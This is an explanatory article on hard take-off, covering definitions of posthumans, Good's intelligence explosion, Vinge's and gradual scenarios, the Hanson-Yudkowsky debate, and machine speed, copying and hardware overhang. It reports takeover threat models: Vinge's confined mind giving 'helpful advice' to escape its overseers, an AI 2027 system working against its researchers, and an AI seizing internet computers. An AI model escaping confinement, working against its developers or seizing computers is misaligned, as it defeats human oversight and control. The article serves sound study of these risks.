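# Hard take-off: posthuman intelligence without a transhuman stage

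## What do "transhuman", "posthuman" and "take-off" mean?

A hard take-off is a hypothetical event in which minds go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within hours, days or months, too fast for people to respond. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers and transhumanists have discussed versions of it since the 1960s. Transhumanists favour using technology to extend human abilities well past their present limits.

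In a hard take-off, posthuman minds emerge quickly, and ordinary people encounter them with no generation of cleverer, longer-lived or partly mechanical people in between. The new minds need not accommodate anyone else.

One of these claims can be true without the others. If brain implants and genetic enhancement failed, AI could improve slowly, over decades, and there would still be no enhanced humans in between. A sudden change could also happen in a world already full of enhanced people. How the new minds would treat everyone else depends partly on what they want, which neither the speed nor the order of events determines.

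### Transhuman, posthuman and baseline human

Much of the vocabulary comes from the *Transhumanist FAQ*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) wrote version 2.1, which the World Transhumanist Association published. He defines a transhuman as an intermediate form between the human and the posthuman, so "posthuman" has to be defined first.

Bostrom defines a posthuman as a possible future being whose basic capacities exceed those of present humans so radically that it is "no longer unambiguously human by our current standards". He illustrates the difference with what many transhumanists hope to become: as far above any living genius as humans are above other primates, immune to ageing, and able to control their own moods and desires.

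Under this definition, a posthuman need not have once been a person. Bostrom allows for wholly synthetic artificial intelligences, biological people profoundly changed by a long series of small modifications, and enhanced uploads. An upload, also called a whole brain emulation, is a detailed computer model of a particular brain. The term also allows for humans and posthumans to exist at the same time, and Bostrom warns against reading "posthuman" to mean that humans are gone.

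"Transhuman" is a looser term. Bostrom traces it to the futurist FM-2030, who coined it as shorthand for "transitional human" and thought the first transhumans already existed. FM-2030's signs of transhumanity included prostheses, plastic surgery, heavy use of telecommunications, a globetrotting life, in vitro fertilisation and the absence of religious belief. Bostrom criticises the list because it is hard to see why frequent travel or plastic surgery would bring someone closer to being posthuman. In a mailing-list message, Bostrom (1999) credited the biologist Julian Huxley with introducing the term earlier, for a related but different concept.

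Bostrom says the concept of "transhuman" is too vague to settle whether people with vaccines and smartphones already qualify. "Baseline human", which means a person without technological enhancement of mind or body, is also vague. Read strictly, it might exclude anyone with a pacemaker. This hardly matters for a hard take-off, because the gap between people with and without pacemakers is tiny compared with the gap between either group and a posthuman. It would matter a good deal in a gradual transition, where many people would be somewhere between baseline human and posthuman.

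Transhumanists have a particular reason to care whether the transhuman stage happens. Bostrom describes their aim as giving people "the option of developing into posthuman persons", while respecting the choice of those who would rather stay as they are. A synthetic mind that became posthuman over a weekend would meet his definition of posthuman, but people would not have had the option of becoming posthuman themselves.

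### Roden's rival account

In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), David Roden defines posthumans by their independence from human society. He develops the idea at length in his book *Posthuman Life* (2014).

He objects that definitions based on greater ability leave out some strange but conceivable cases. Human descendants might gain powers that nobody yet has a concept for and lose some that people prize. For example, if they came to share a rich way of thinking without language, they might lose the kind of belief or desire that a sentence can express. It would be odd to call that change an enhancement or to call the resulting beings human.

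Roden starts from the "Wide Human", his term for the planet-wide system of biological people and the languages, legal codes, cities and computer networks that have grown up with them. Something belongs to this system as long as it depends on the system to keep functioning and contributes to its operation. Toothbrushes, mobile phones and domesticated animals are all "wide humans".

Descent is wide in the same way. A wide human descendant is anything that a technically mediated process produces from some part of the system, whether that part is biological or technological, or from an earlier wide human descendant. A posthuman is then a wide human descendant that meets one of two conditions:

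- it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration; or
- it is a wide descendant of such a being.

Roden says that such things go "feral". In a later restatement, *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018), he explains that only agents can disconnect. Without that condition, ruins and discarded phones would count as posthuman once they lost their use. By an agent he means only a system that maintains itself and can exploit its surroundings to survive.

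Some important cases are posthuman by Bostrom's definition but not by Roden's, or the reverse. An AI that outthinks everyone alive but runs on hardware that people maintain is posthuman by Bostrom's definition and still a wide human by Roden's. A self-copying machine of modest intellect that kept itself going without human help would be posthuman by Roden's definition but not by Bostrom's, although Roden thinks beings with less than human capacities are unlikely to disconnect. Roden noted in 2013 that the AI of the time was not posthuman by his definition, because it needed people to build and maintain it and human artefacts to power it, as AI still does.

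A program could also pass the two tests at different times. One that improved itself enormously in one week inside a data centre would pass Bostrom's test that week. It would pass Roden's only when it could do without the power stations, chip factories and repair crews that people run, which might take much longer. The claim that the change is fast is about ability, so Bostrom's sense suits it better. Roden's sense is more relevant to whether posthumans would have to leave room for people, since a mind that still needs human repair crews has a reason to keep them. Roden thinks disconnection could be gradual, and slow even compared with a human lifetime.

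Another difference is that transhumanists make the ethical claim that improving people through technology would be good, while Roden makes only the metaphysical claim that posthumans could exist. A review of his *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes this difference as one of the most important in the book. Roden adds that people can learn what posthumans would be like only by making them, becoming them or watching them appear.

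The drawback of this modesty, which Roden accepted by 2018, is that his thesis gives no criteria for telling when a disconnection has occurred. His extreme case is a "hyperplastic" agent, one that can alter its own structure in arbitrarily fine detail. He argues that the ordinary vocabulary of belief and desire would be useless to such an agent, and that people might not recognise it as an agent at all. The reviewer worried instead that an agent need not be a moral agent, and that Roden's treatment of morality dwells on reflection and deliberation while neglecting motivation and emotion. Bostrom's definition is vague about borderline cases, but it at least gives an observer something to look for.

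### Superintelligence and the routes to it

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that can "radically outperform the best human brains" at almost everything, from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it outperforms humans in only one field.

Bostrom distinguishes between weak and strong superintelligence. Weak superintelligence is a human mind running faster. An upload running at a thousand times the speed of a brain would have a thousand times as many thoughts in an afternoon, and the outside world would seem very slow to it. Strong superintelligence is also qualitatively smarter. Vinge had already made this distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he asked whether a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years, would have a single human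 thought. Bostrom is not sure the distinction is sharp, because a person who lived long enough, made no errors and had enough scrap paper could in principle compute anything a computer can. But this would take so long that the equivalence is only theoretical, and time is central to a hard take-off.

A synthetic superintelligence is a posthuman by Bostrom's definition. A posthuman may not be superintelligent, however, because basic capacities include more than intellect, and a being might exceed the human range mainly in health and lifespan. The posthumans in a hard take-off are superintelligent.

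Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, listed four ways such minds might come about. These ways differ in what becomes superhuman, and so in whether enhanced people appear along the way.

| Vinge's route | What becomes superhuman | Does it pass through enhanced humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent | A machine | No |
| Large computer networks that "wake up" | A network and its users | Partly: it depends on what the users contribute |
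| Interfaces so intimate that users count as superhumanly intelligent | A person joined to a computer | Yes |
| Biological improvement of the human intellect | A person | Yes |

The network route is hard to classify. Vinge includes the "associated users" in the entity that wakes up, and later in the essay he classes networks and interfaces as intelligence amplification, by which he means raising human intelligence through closer work with computers. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test, and he noted that system administrators already relied on the "group mind" of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. On that reading, the network route does involve enhancing people, though it enhances the group more than any one member. In another passage, however, he imagines embedded computers becoming so common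 that human artefacts as a whole seem to wake up suddenly, and this version leaves out the users.

So only the machine route clearly skips the transhuman stage, and Vinge thought amplification was very likely "a much easier road" to superhumanity than pure AI. The list by itself therefore gives no reason to expect that stage to be skipped. That conclusion needs a further reason to think that machines, once they reached a certain level, would improve too fast for people to keep up.

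### Good's argument

The usual reason comes from the statistician I. J. Good, although the thought is older than his paper. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, quotes Alan Turing in 1951 to the effect that thinking machines, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The same timeline dates Good's first description of the mechanism to 1959. The famous statement followed six years later, when Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued in three steps:

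1. Let an ultraintelligent machine be one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
3. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's "ultraintelligent" means much the same as "superintelligent". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge, who quotes the passage, thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences.

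In Good's argument, people design only the first ultraintelligent machine, and such machines design all the later ones. Good expected that building the first would require a better understanding of the human brain, and he declined to guess what principles the later designs would use. Writers now call this process recursive self-improvement, in which gains in an AI system's ability speed up its next gains. Good's three steps include no timetable, and whether each round of improvement would come faster than the last is an empirical question.

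### Take-off

"Take-off" means the transition from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman intelligence. A hard take-off happens within hours, days or months, too fast for people to respond. A soft take-off, also called a gradual transition, takes years or decades.

The start and end of a take-off both need careful definition. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole. Bostrom sets a lower bar by comparing a superintelligence with the best individual brains. A machine could outdo any single physicist or diplomat well before it outdid all of them working together, with their laboratories and a few centuries of accumulated results. Two people might therefore watch the same events and disagree about how long the take-off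 lasted because they defined its end differently.

"Take-off" is also a narrower term than "the singularity", which Vinge popularized to mean a point beyond which existing models of the world must be thrown away. Bostrom describes the singularity as a conjectured point at which technology transforms the world almost beyond recognition within "months, days, or even just hours", most likely because a rapidly self-enhancing intelligence has appeared. He notes that people often add that nothing after that point can be predicted, and he objects that this claim needs a separate argument. The speed of a change doesn't determine whether its result is predictable. A dam bursting above a town, for example, is abrupt but has a foreseeable result.

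## How would a hard take-off differ from a gradual transition?

Vernor Vinge described a hard take-off several times between 1993 and 2008, and the details changed over time. More writers have described a gradual transition, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher Max More. They disagree with Vinge about more than speed, because in most of their accounts people change along with the machines.

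### Vinge's accounts of the hard version

In his 1993 essay, Vinge expected the trigger to surprise even the researchers responsible for it. He imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been tweaking some parameters. He could describe what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" later only by analogy to the rise of humankind.

The analogy with how humans outpaced other animals gives a reason to expect a fast take-off. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, because each change has to be tested in the real world. People can run the test in their heads, which Vinge thought let them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such tests faster still would outpace people in the same way. He also expected software to lag behind hardware, so the first such machine would already have more computing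 power than a brain.

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. In one reply he told what he called "a grim little story". Two states each run a military programme to build a superintelligence, and each believes that whoever finishes first will win outright. They spy on each other with better and better technology until the race comes down to its final hours, when both take very big chances. Vinge thought this might be a real extinction event. In this story, the take-off is fast partly because both governments see it coming and hurry.

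In the same discussion, Vinge ranked the outcomes by likelihood, though he admitted that it was foolish to bet. He put first a very hard take-off that arises from large numbers of small computers working together. He put second the possibility that no singularity happens, because engineers never learn to manage the complexity of large software. He ranked both above the gentlest route he considered, in which society and its networks slowly become a superhuman being.

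The best-known figure for the length of a hard take-off comes from a talk by Vinge (2005), who defined it as lasting "perhaps less than 100 hours" and arriving "without obvious precursors". He compared its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake and thought it might well be beyond any rational planning. It might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup that nobody quite intended, or as the climax of an arms race. A soft take-off would last years, and people might still argue afterwards about when it started and ended.

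Vinge's model for the hard version was "Blood Music", a story that Greg Bear published in 1983 and later expanded into a novel. Vinge had already cited it in 1993 for its picture of major changes within hours. According to EBSCO's *Blood Music by Greg Bear*, a bioengineer named Vergil Ulam alters some of his own white blood cells to work like computers, then injects himself with them when his employer fires him. The cells become conscious, learn to communicate and threaten to spread, and a friend eventually kills Ulam. The posthumans are the cells living inside Ulam rather than a computer, but the story has the features Vinge wanted: one unauthorised experiment, no public warning, and new minds that owe little to the person who made them.

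The take-off is less accidental in Vinge's 2008 account in *IEEE Spectrum*. In the passage that Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes, a research group is working through the possible settings of a general theory of intelligence. One experiment "finally gets things right", and the result transforms the world within hours. Vinge gave two reasons for thinking this possible. One was the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which in 2003 reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes. The other was again the rise of humans among the animals.

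Neither argument shows that a hard take-off could happen within hours. Slammer copied itself quickly but didn't improve as it spread, so it shows how fast a finished program can spread, not how fast a program can improve. Early humans changed the world far faster than other animals could, but they still took many thousands of years. If machines outpaced people by the same factor, the result could be very fast by human standards, but how fast depends on what the machines have to wait for. After the 1998 exchange, Hanson complained that Vinge held dramatic opinions about speed and would not elaborate on them or defend them.

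Vinge's accounts of the warning signs also seem to conflict. In 2005 he described a hard take-off as having no obvious precursors, but in 1993 he had listed several symptoms to watch for: automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs, unemployment caused by technology would finally become real, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever sooner. Both accounts could be true if the avalanche comparison holds. People can know that a slope is loaded with snow without knowing which skier will set it off, or when. On this reading, a hard take-off could follow years of obvious progress in AI and still surprise everyone when it began.

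### The gradual version

In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), a published exchange of messages, More distinguished two things that people call the singularity, apart from a limit on prediction. One is a runaway in which superintelligent AI immediately follows human-level AI and people have no guaranteed place. The other, which he expected, is a "surge" from the human condition through a transhuman period to a posthuman one.

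The surge More expected would be fast by historical standards but slower than the take-off Vinge described. More thought the transhuman transition was already beginning in 2002, and his best guess for the posthuman stage was around the middle of the century. He expected people to go through the transition in stages and at different times. For instance, he thought it fairly likely that they would achieve very long lives before superintelligence. He granted that a single runaway AI was entirely possible, but doubted that brain-level hardware would lead straight to superhuman minds, partly because businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology.

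Kurzweil agreed about the surge and modeled it mathematically. He assumed that the computing power a given sum of money buys (V) is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W), so V = aW. He also assumed that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so dW/dt = bV. Together these give dW/dt = abW, which means that knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. Kurzweil then argued that the doubling time had been shrinking, from three years early in the twentieth century to two in the middle and one by 2002.

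In this model, each stage follows from the one before without a break, and Kurzweil believed that he could describe the stages in order, including distinct periods of transhuman and posthuman development. He described a "knee of the curve" after which growth looks explosive, but an exponential curve has no such point. Any stretch of it looks like any other once the vertical scale is adjusted, so the position of the apparent knee depends on the graph's scale. He also expected people to connect themselves to the technology, which would let some of them understand changes that nobody could have followed in 2002.

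Moravec is harder to classify. Vinge listed him with Kurzweil as an author of soft take-offs, and in 1998 described a Moravec scenario in which old-style humans keep the Earth while ruthless competition prevails everywhere else, but More named the runaway AI version after him. Vinge seems to have been sorting scenarios by how long they take, while More seems to have been interested in whether people keep a place in them. A transition could take decades and still end with machines far ahead of everyone.

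In IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), the roboticist Rodney Brooks described a gradual transition in which people play a larger role. He saw the singularity as a period rather than an event. In his account, machines become more intelligent with each generation, under ordinary economic and social pressures, and people put the same technologies into their own bodies. Brooks therefore expected people to stay a step ahead of the machines, and thought that by the time machines could take over, there would be no purely biological "us" to take over from. His expectation depends on the technology being as easy to put into a person as into a robot, which nobody had shown.

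The main differences between the two versions are these:

| | Hard version | Gradual version |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Hours or days; under 100 hours in Vinge's talk | Years for Vinge, decades for More |
| Warning signs | Years of general progress, perhaps, but nothing that dates the onset | Each stage is visible and leads to the next |
| Who is ahead | Whoever ran the experiment, then the new mind itself | Many people, firms and machines at different stages |
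| Chances to correct mistakes | Almost none after the trigger, so precautions must already be in place | Many, though people may waste them |
| Role of enhanced humans | None is needed | Central: people become posthuman by degrees |

The last row has an exception. Vinge wrote in 1998 that intelligence amplification might develop slowly and then, once it worked, become explosive. The first enhanced people would then start a hard take-off, and everyone else would face them much as they would face a machine. In 2005 he hoped instead that amplified researchers could keep up as a runaway approached. He suggested that someone might then be able to think about the transition while it happened, but did not claim that this would slow it.

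### An intermediate case

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to speed up its own AI research. In March 2027 the company has a system that writes software better than the best human engineers, and by September it has one that is better than any human at AI research. In the branch where the company presses on, it has a successor far better than people in nearly every field by the end of the year.

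The first interval is about six months and the second about three, so the transition from superhuman programmer to superintelligence takes roughly nine months and involves no enhanced humans. That is about sixty times as long as Vinge's 100 hours, but still much too short for anyone to raise a generation of enhanced children or for most institutions to reorganise.

The scenario does contain warnings. Researchers find evidence that their best system is working against them, someone leaks it to the press, and a small committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the system. The story has two endings, depending on their choice. Vinge's versions have no such scene because events move too fast for a committee to meet. Nine months leaves enough time, though the committee must decide under the pressure of a race with China and can't be sure how to read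 the evidence. The scenario illustrates in detail what its writers think could happen, but it isn't evidence that events would keep to that schedule.

### Yardsticks for fast and slow

Whether *AI 2027* describes a hard take-off depends on the definition. LessWrong, a discussion forum with a reference section on AI risk, calls a take-off hard if it takes months rather than years, so the scenario's nine months qualify. The scenario fits neither of Vinge's two definitions, which leave out take-offs lasting between 100 hours and several years.

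Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies take-offs by how long it takes to get from roughly human-level ability to a system far more intelligent than all of present humanity combined. A fast take-off lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom based these categories on what people could do in the time available. In a slow take-off, governments could try out policies and found new institutions. In a moderate one, they could react but would have little time to understand the situation first. In a fast one, the outcome would depend on preparations made beforehand. The take-off in *AI 2027* is moderate by this standard.

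These yardsticks all require someone to measure intelligence, or at least to say when a machine has passed a certain level. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that uses economic output instead. A take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

At recent growth rates of around 3% a year, world output takes more than twenty years to double. In a "slow" take-off in Christiano's sense, it would double in four, which means growth of about 19% a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown. His point was that people would live through this period before growth became faster still. He also stressed that slow doesn't mean late, since AI would have large effects sooner than in a fast take-off.

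*AI 2027* would probably count as fast by this test, since its superintelligence arrives before AI has had four years to double the economy, and Vinge's scenario certainly would. Economists already collect the data the test needs, but it measures AI's effect on the economy, and AI's ability could grow faster than that effect. A system might become superintelligent while its owners kept it from customers, and output figures would show the change only later.

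### Speed, jumps and concentration

Much of the confusion about take-off comes from treating three questions as one: how long the change takes, whether ability rises smoothly or in a jump, and whether a single project or the whole economy causes the change.

A smooth change can be very fast. If an AI system's ability doubled every day, it would grow a thousandfold in ten days without ever making a jump. Conversely, one discovery might take machines from clumsy to roughly human overnight, and decades might then pass before anyone improved on it. Christiano's case for a slow take-off rests partly on jumps being unlikely. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world a good deal. In Vinge's scenario, by contrast, a research group's experiment finally works, and there is no slightly worse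 version to learn from.

The change could be concentrated in one project or spread across many, whether it is fast or slow. Every country might go through a take-off within the same month, using systems that many firms built and sold to each other, or a single company might creep ahead of its rivals over twenty years. The hard take-off that people fear most is quick, abrupt and the work of one project, but evidence for one of these features is not automatically evidence for the others.

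The longest argument about concentration began in late 2008, when Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another: tool A improves B, B improves C, C improves D, and D improves A. The company keeps the improvements to itself and repeats the cycle until its costs are so low that it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success. By his count, no more than three such periods of mutual improvement in human history had been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

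Hanson then offered a real case. In 1962 the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 his brilliant team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson argued that this was because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to do better.

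Yudkowsky replied that the important difference was recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next round of work or changes its own structure. He thought that this, together with the way early wins build on each other, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He added that an AI, unlike any tool company, might seize the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and he didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

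Each man's main example has a weakness. Engelbart's tools helped people who still thought, argued and typed at human speed, so his failure shows little about a system that does the thinking itself. The rise of human brains shows one species outcompeting others over a very long time, not one group pulling away from rivals who have the same kind of brain and can copy what it does.

How far the best competitor pulls ahead probably depends mostly on how easily others can copy it. Hanson listed conditions that make this lead larger or smaller. It grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when past wins help with future ones. It shrinks when competitors buy from one another, share standards or learn each other's secrets. He thought this explained why the form of life that now exists seems to have eliminated every rival form, while farming and industry, which spread when information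 leaked more easily, produced much less lopsided results. Yudkowsky accepted the list but objected to a title that presented it as reasons for machines to be friendly, since a mind more powerful than all others could still leave people alone if its goals gave it reason to. He would have called the subject "Local vs. Global Takeoff".

Speed bears on their dispute because a lead that hardly matters in a slow take-off could be decisive in a fast one. Suppose that two projects both double the ability of their systems every month and that one is three months ahead. The leader's system is always eight times as capable. If the doublings came every week instead, the same three months would allow thirteen doublings, and the leader's system would be more than 8,000 times as capable. This calculation assumes that the second project learns nothing from the first, but Hanson argues that it usually would.

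## Why might a machine mind start far ahead of people?

The first machine to reach roughly human ability might have a large lead over people from the day it started. It could think faster, run many copies of itself at once, or spread onto existing computers. It might also cross a threshold because someone found an insight that earlier machines lacked. None of these advantages requires the machine to improve its own design, though each would give recursive self-improvement a better start.

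### Speed of thought

Yudkowsky (2013) compared the speeds of brains and processors in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. A neuron needs at least a millisecond to recover after it fires, and neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. A person who recognises a face in one second does it in about a hundred consecutive steps, however many neurons take part in each. A processor's transistors switch billions of times a second, so it can carry out at least ten million times as many consecutive steps in the same time.

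One step in a computer does much less than one step in the brain, so a computer whose processor runs ten million times as fast as a neuron wouldn't necessarily think that much faster than a person. A neuron combines signals from many other neurons before it fires, and billions of neurons do this at the same time. One processor operation might only multiply two numbers. If a program needed ten million operations in a row to match one step in the brain, it would think no faster than a person. Yudkowsky accepted that the first advanced AI might think more slowly than people while using much of the world's available computing power, although he expected it to be quick at some things, such as arithmetic.

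The value of a speed advantage also depends on how long it lasts. In Vinge's 100 hours, a mind running at a million times human speed would have 100 million hours of thought, or about 11,400 years, which is roughly how long people have been farming. At 100 times human speed, it would have 10,000 hours, or about 1.1 years, which is as many hours as a full-time employee works in five years.

Yudkowsky thought speed of thought was valuable because discoveries build on one another. Nobody could invent the transistor until someone had discovered electricity, so doubling the number of researchers doesn't always halve the time needed to get a result. Researchers who thought twice as fast might halve it, at least in a field like pure mathematics, where they don't have to wait for experiments.

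Current models are much closer to the lower speed than to the higher one. They produce text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measured 54 tokens a second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives a speed for the August 2026 release of the largest model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) ranks 87 models as of June. The table converts some of these speeds to words and compares them with ordinary speech, which is about 150 words a minute.

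| Model | Tokens per second | Words per minute, roughly | Multiple of speaking speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury 2 | 1,075 | 48,000 | 320 | MEO Advisors |
| gpt-oss-120b | 358 | 16,000 | 107 | MEO Advisors |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 222 | 10,000 | 67 | MEO Advisors |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 3,500 | 23 | *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 54 | 2,400 | 16 | Artificial Analysis |

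Astra was among the most capable models of September 2026 and is the slowest in the table. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists a later OpenAI release, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Writing speed is also a poor measure of thinking speed, because models write different amounts before they reach an answer. In Artificial Analysis's (2026) main set of tests, Astra used about 27,000 tokens per task and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 to get the same score. Fable would have to write almost three times as fast to finish in the same time.

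Timing whole jobs avoids this problem. Early results in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* suggest that leading models do certain professional tasks about 100 times faster than human experts. That matches the lower speed in the 100-hour example, but only for tasks the models can already do, so it doesn't show that a model could do five years of a scientist's work in a long weekend.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

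Vinge thought that even a "weakly superhuman" mind, one that is merely faster than ours, would be dangerous. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers so that people could use their results safely. Vinge replied by asking readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he argued, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio, they would have almost two years to plan their next message while their masters spent one minute reading the last.

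Vinge also thought such a mind would probably "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time. He didn't explain why, but a mind running at a million times human speed would experience three weeks as more than 57,000 years, and nobody knows whether a humanlike mind could stay sane or interested for that long. Burnout might not matter much for a machine, because its operators could restart it from a saved copy.

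A strongly superhuman mind would be better than ours as well as faster. Speed alone might never produce such a mind, which Vinge illustrated with the example of a dog's mind run at high speed. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. He guessed that a strongly superhuman mind would have many components, some as capable as a person but doing only minor jobs. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was based on the weak kind, and that the strong kind was a better guide to the world afterwards.

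A weakly superhuman mind could do whatever a patient and well-organised group of people could do in the same number of subjective years. It would invent things earlier than people would, but they could probably follow its reasoning if they had the time. The abilities of a strongly superhuman mind are harder to predict, since it might have ideas that no person could have. Yudkowsky's example was linear algebra, which some people never understand. With unlimited time and paper, such a person could simulate the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann by hand, but would still not understand linear algebra, even though the simulation would.

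Yudkowsky therefore ranked better minds above faster or larger ones, and put a greater number of minds last, though he admitted that this ranking was informal. A mind that was only faster would still leave people no time to respond. But a hard take-off in the full sense ends with vastly more intelligent minds, which speed alone may not produce.

### Copying

A new human expert takes decades to raise and train. A developer who has trained one expert machine can run thousands of copies as soon as enough computers are available, and could start with the computers used to train the first one.

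A rough calculation gives the number of copies. During training, a computer processes each token and then works out how to adjust the model, which altogether takes about three times as much arithmetic as processing a token when the model is in use. If a developer trains a model on D tokens in T seconds, and each copy then produces s tokens a second, the same computers could run about

N = 3D / (T × s)

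copies. The size of the model drops out, because a larger model costs proportionately more both to train and to run.

Suppose that training uses 30 trillion tokens and takes 100 days, and that each copy runs at Astra's measured speed of 54 tokens a second. The formula then gives about 190,000 copies. The token count and training time are illustrative assumptions, not disclosed figures for Astra or any other model. The result is too high in one respect, because chips usually do less useful arithmetic per second when they generate text one token at a time than when they train. If this cut capacity by nine-tenths, about 19,000 copies would remain. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as about 80,000 people on forty-hour weeks.

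Those hours would be worth less than the total suggests if the copies couldn't divide the work. Yudkowsky points out that a processor split into ten parts, with little communication between them, can do no better than the original on any problem and does much worse on many. Human groups also lose a great deal when they pool their efforts. He cites Garry Kasparov's chess win against "the World", a large crowd that voted on its moves. Thousands of copies of one model might also make the same mistakes.

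Machines might cooperate much better than people do. Yudkowsky imagined thousands of Einsteins who could pass complete skills to one another, whereas people have to teach skills slowly through speech and writing. But he also suggested that the largest gain may have come when people could first share knowledge at all, so sharing it more perfectly might add much less.

### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is existing computing power that a new AI system could immediately use to run faster or run more copies. Vinge expected software to lag behind hardware, which is an early version of this idea.

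Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, put the point more strongly in a talk that David Wood describes in *Future Technology*. Tallinn argued that computers would keep getting faster while researchers looked for the right algorithm, so the first AI would probably run on a machine "several orders of magnitude faster than needed for human level intelligence". For instance, if the program came 15 years after the first adequate computer and computing power doubled every 18 months, computers would by then be about a thousand times faster than necessary. Tallinn was answering the idea that people would gradually merge with their machines. He compared the new AI to a high-speed train, and the people hoping to merge with it to hitch-hikers on the track.

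The argument depends on the computers being ready before the program, but with language models the program came first. Much of their progress came from training them with more computing power, and developers bought chips for that purpose. Yudkowsky had allowed for something like this in 2013. His list of ways an intelligence explosion might begin included somebody with money putting an unprecedented amount of computing power into algorithms that "don't entirely fail to scale". If human-level AI arrives this way, it will probably need a large share of the best computers just to run, leaving less idle hardware for it to expand into.

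Tallinn also thought that the first AI could take over the internet's computers for its own use. That would be awkward for a large language model. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. At one byte per parameter, one copy would fill the memory of 100 ordinary 16-gigabyte computers, which would have to exchange data constantly over slow connections. A model that broke into data centres would find much more suitable machines, but it would have to compete with the owners to use them.

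A new kind of overhang could still appear if someone made AI much more efficient. A method that cut the computing power needed for a task to a tenth would be like having ten times as many chips, as soon as developers installed the new software. Efficiency sometimes improves quickly. In a set of coding tests, Artificial Analysis found that Astra used a third as many tokens per task as the previous OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored higher. But each token cost two and a half times as much, and the average task cost about 15% more. Prices are an imperfect guide to computing power, but they suggest that the saving in hardware, if there was one, was much smaller than the saving in tokens.

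### A missing insight

Tallinn argued that the right algorithm could arrive without warning, as when Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993 after mathematicians had tried for centuries. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an incomplete proof doesn't establish the theorem, while a machine with only some human abilities can be useful and profitable. Its makers therefore have a reason to release it before they find the rest.

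A more serious version of the argument draws on human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, though ours are about four times as large, and natural selection can add only a limited number of genetic changes at a time. Yet only humans build nuclear power plants. Yudkowsky argued that selection for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans happened to produce a brain that could also learn physics. A fairly small change in design must therefore be able to produce a large gain in general ability. If AI researchers found a similar change, they might go from a system much less capable than a person to one much more capable, with little in between.

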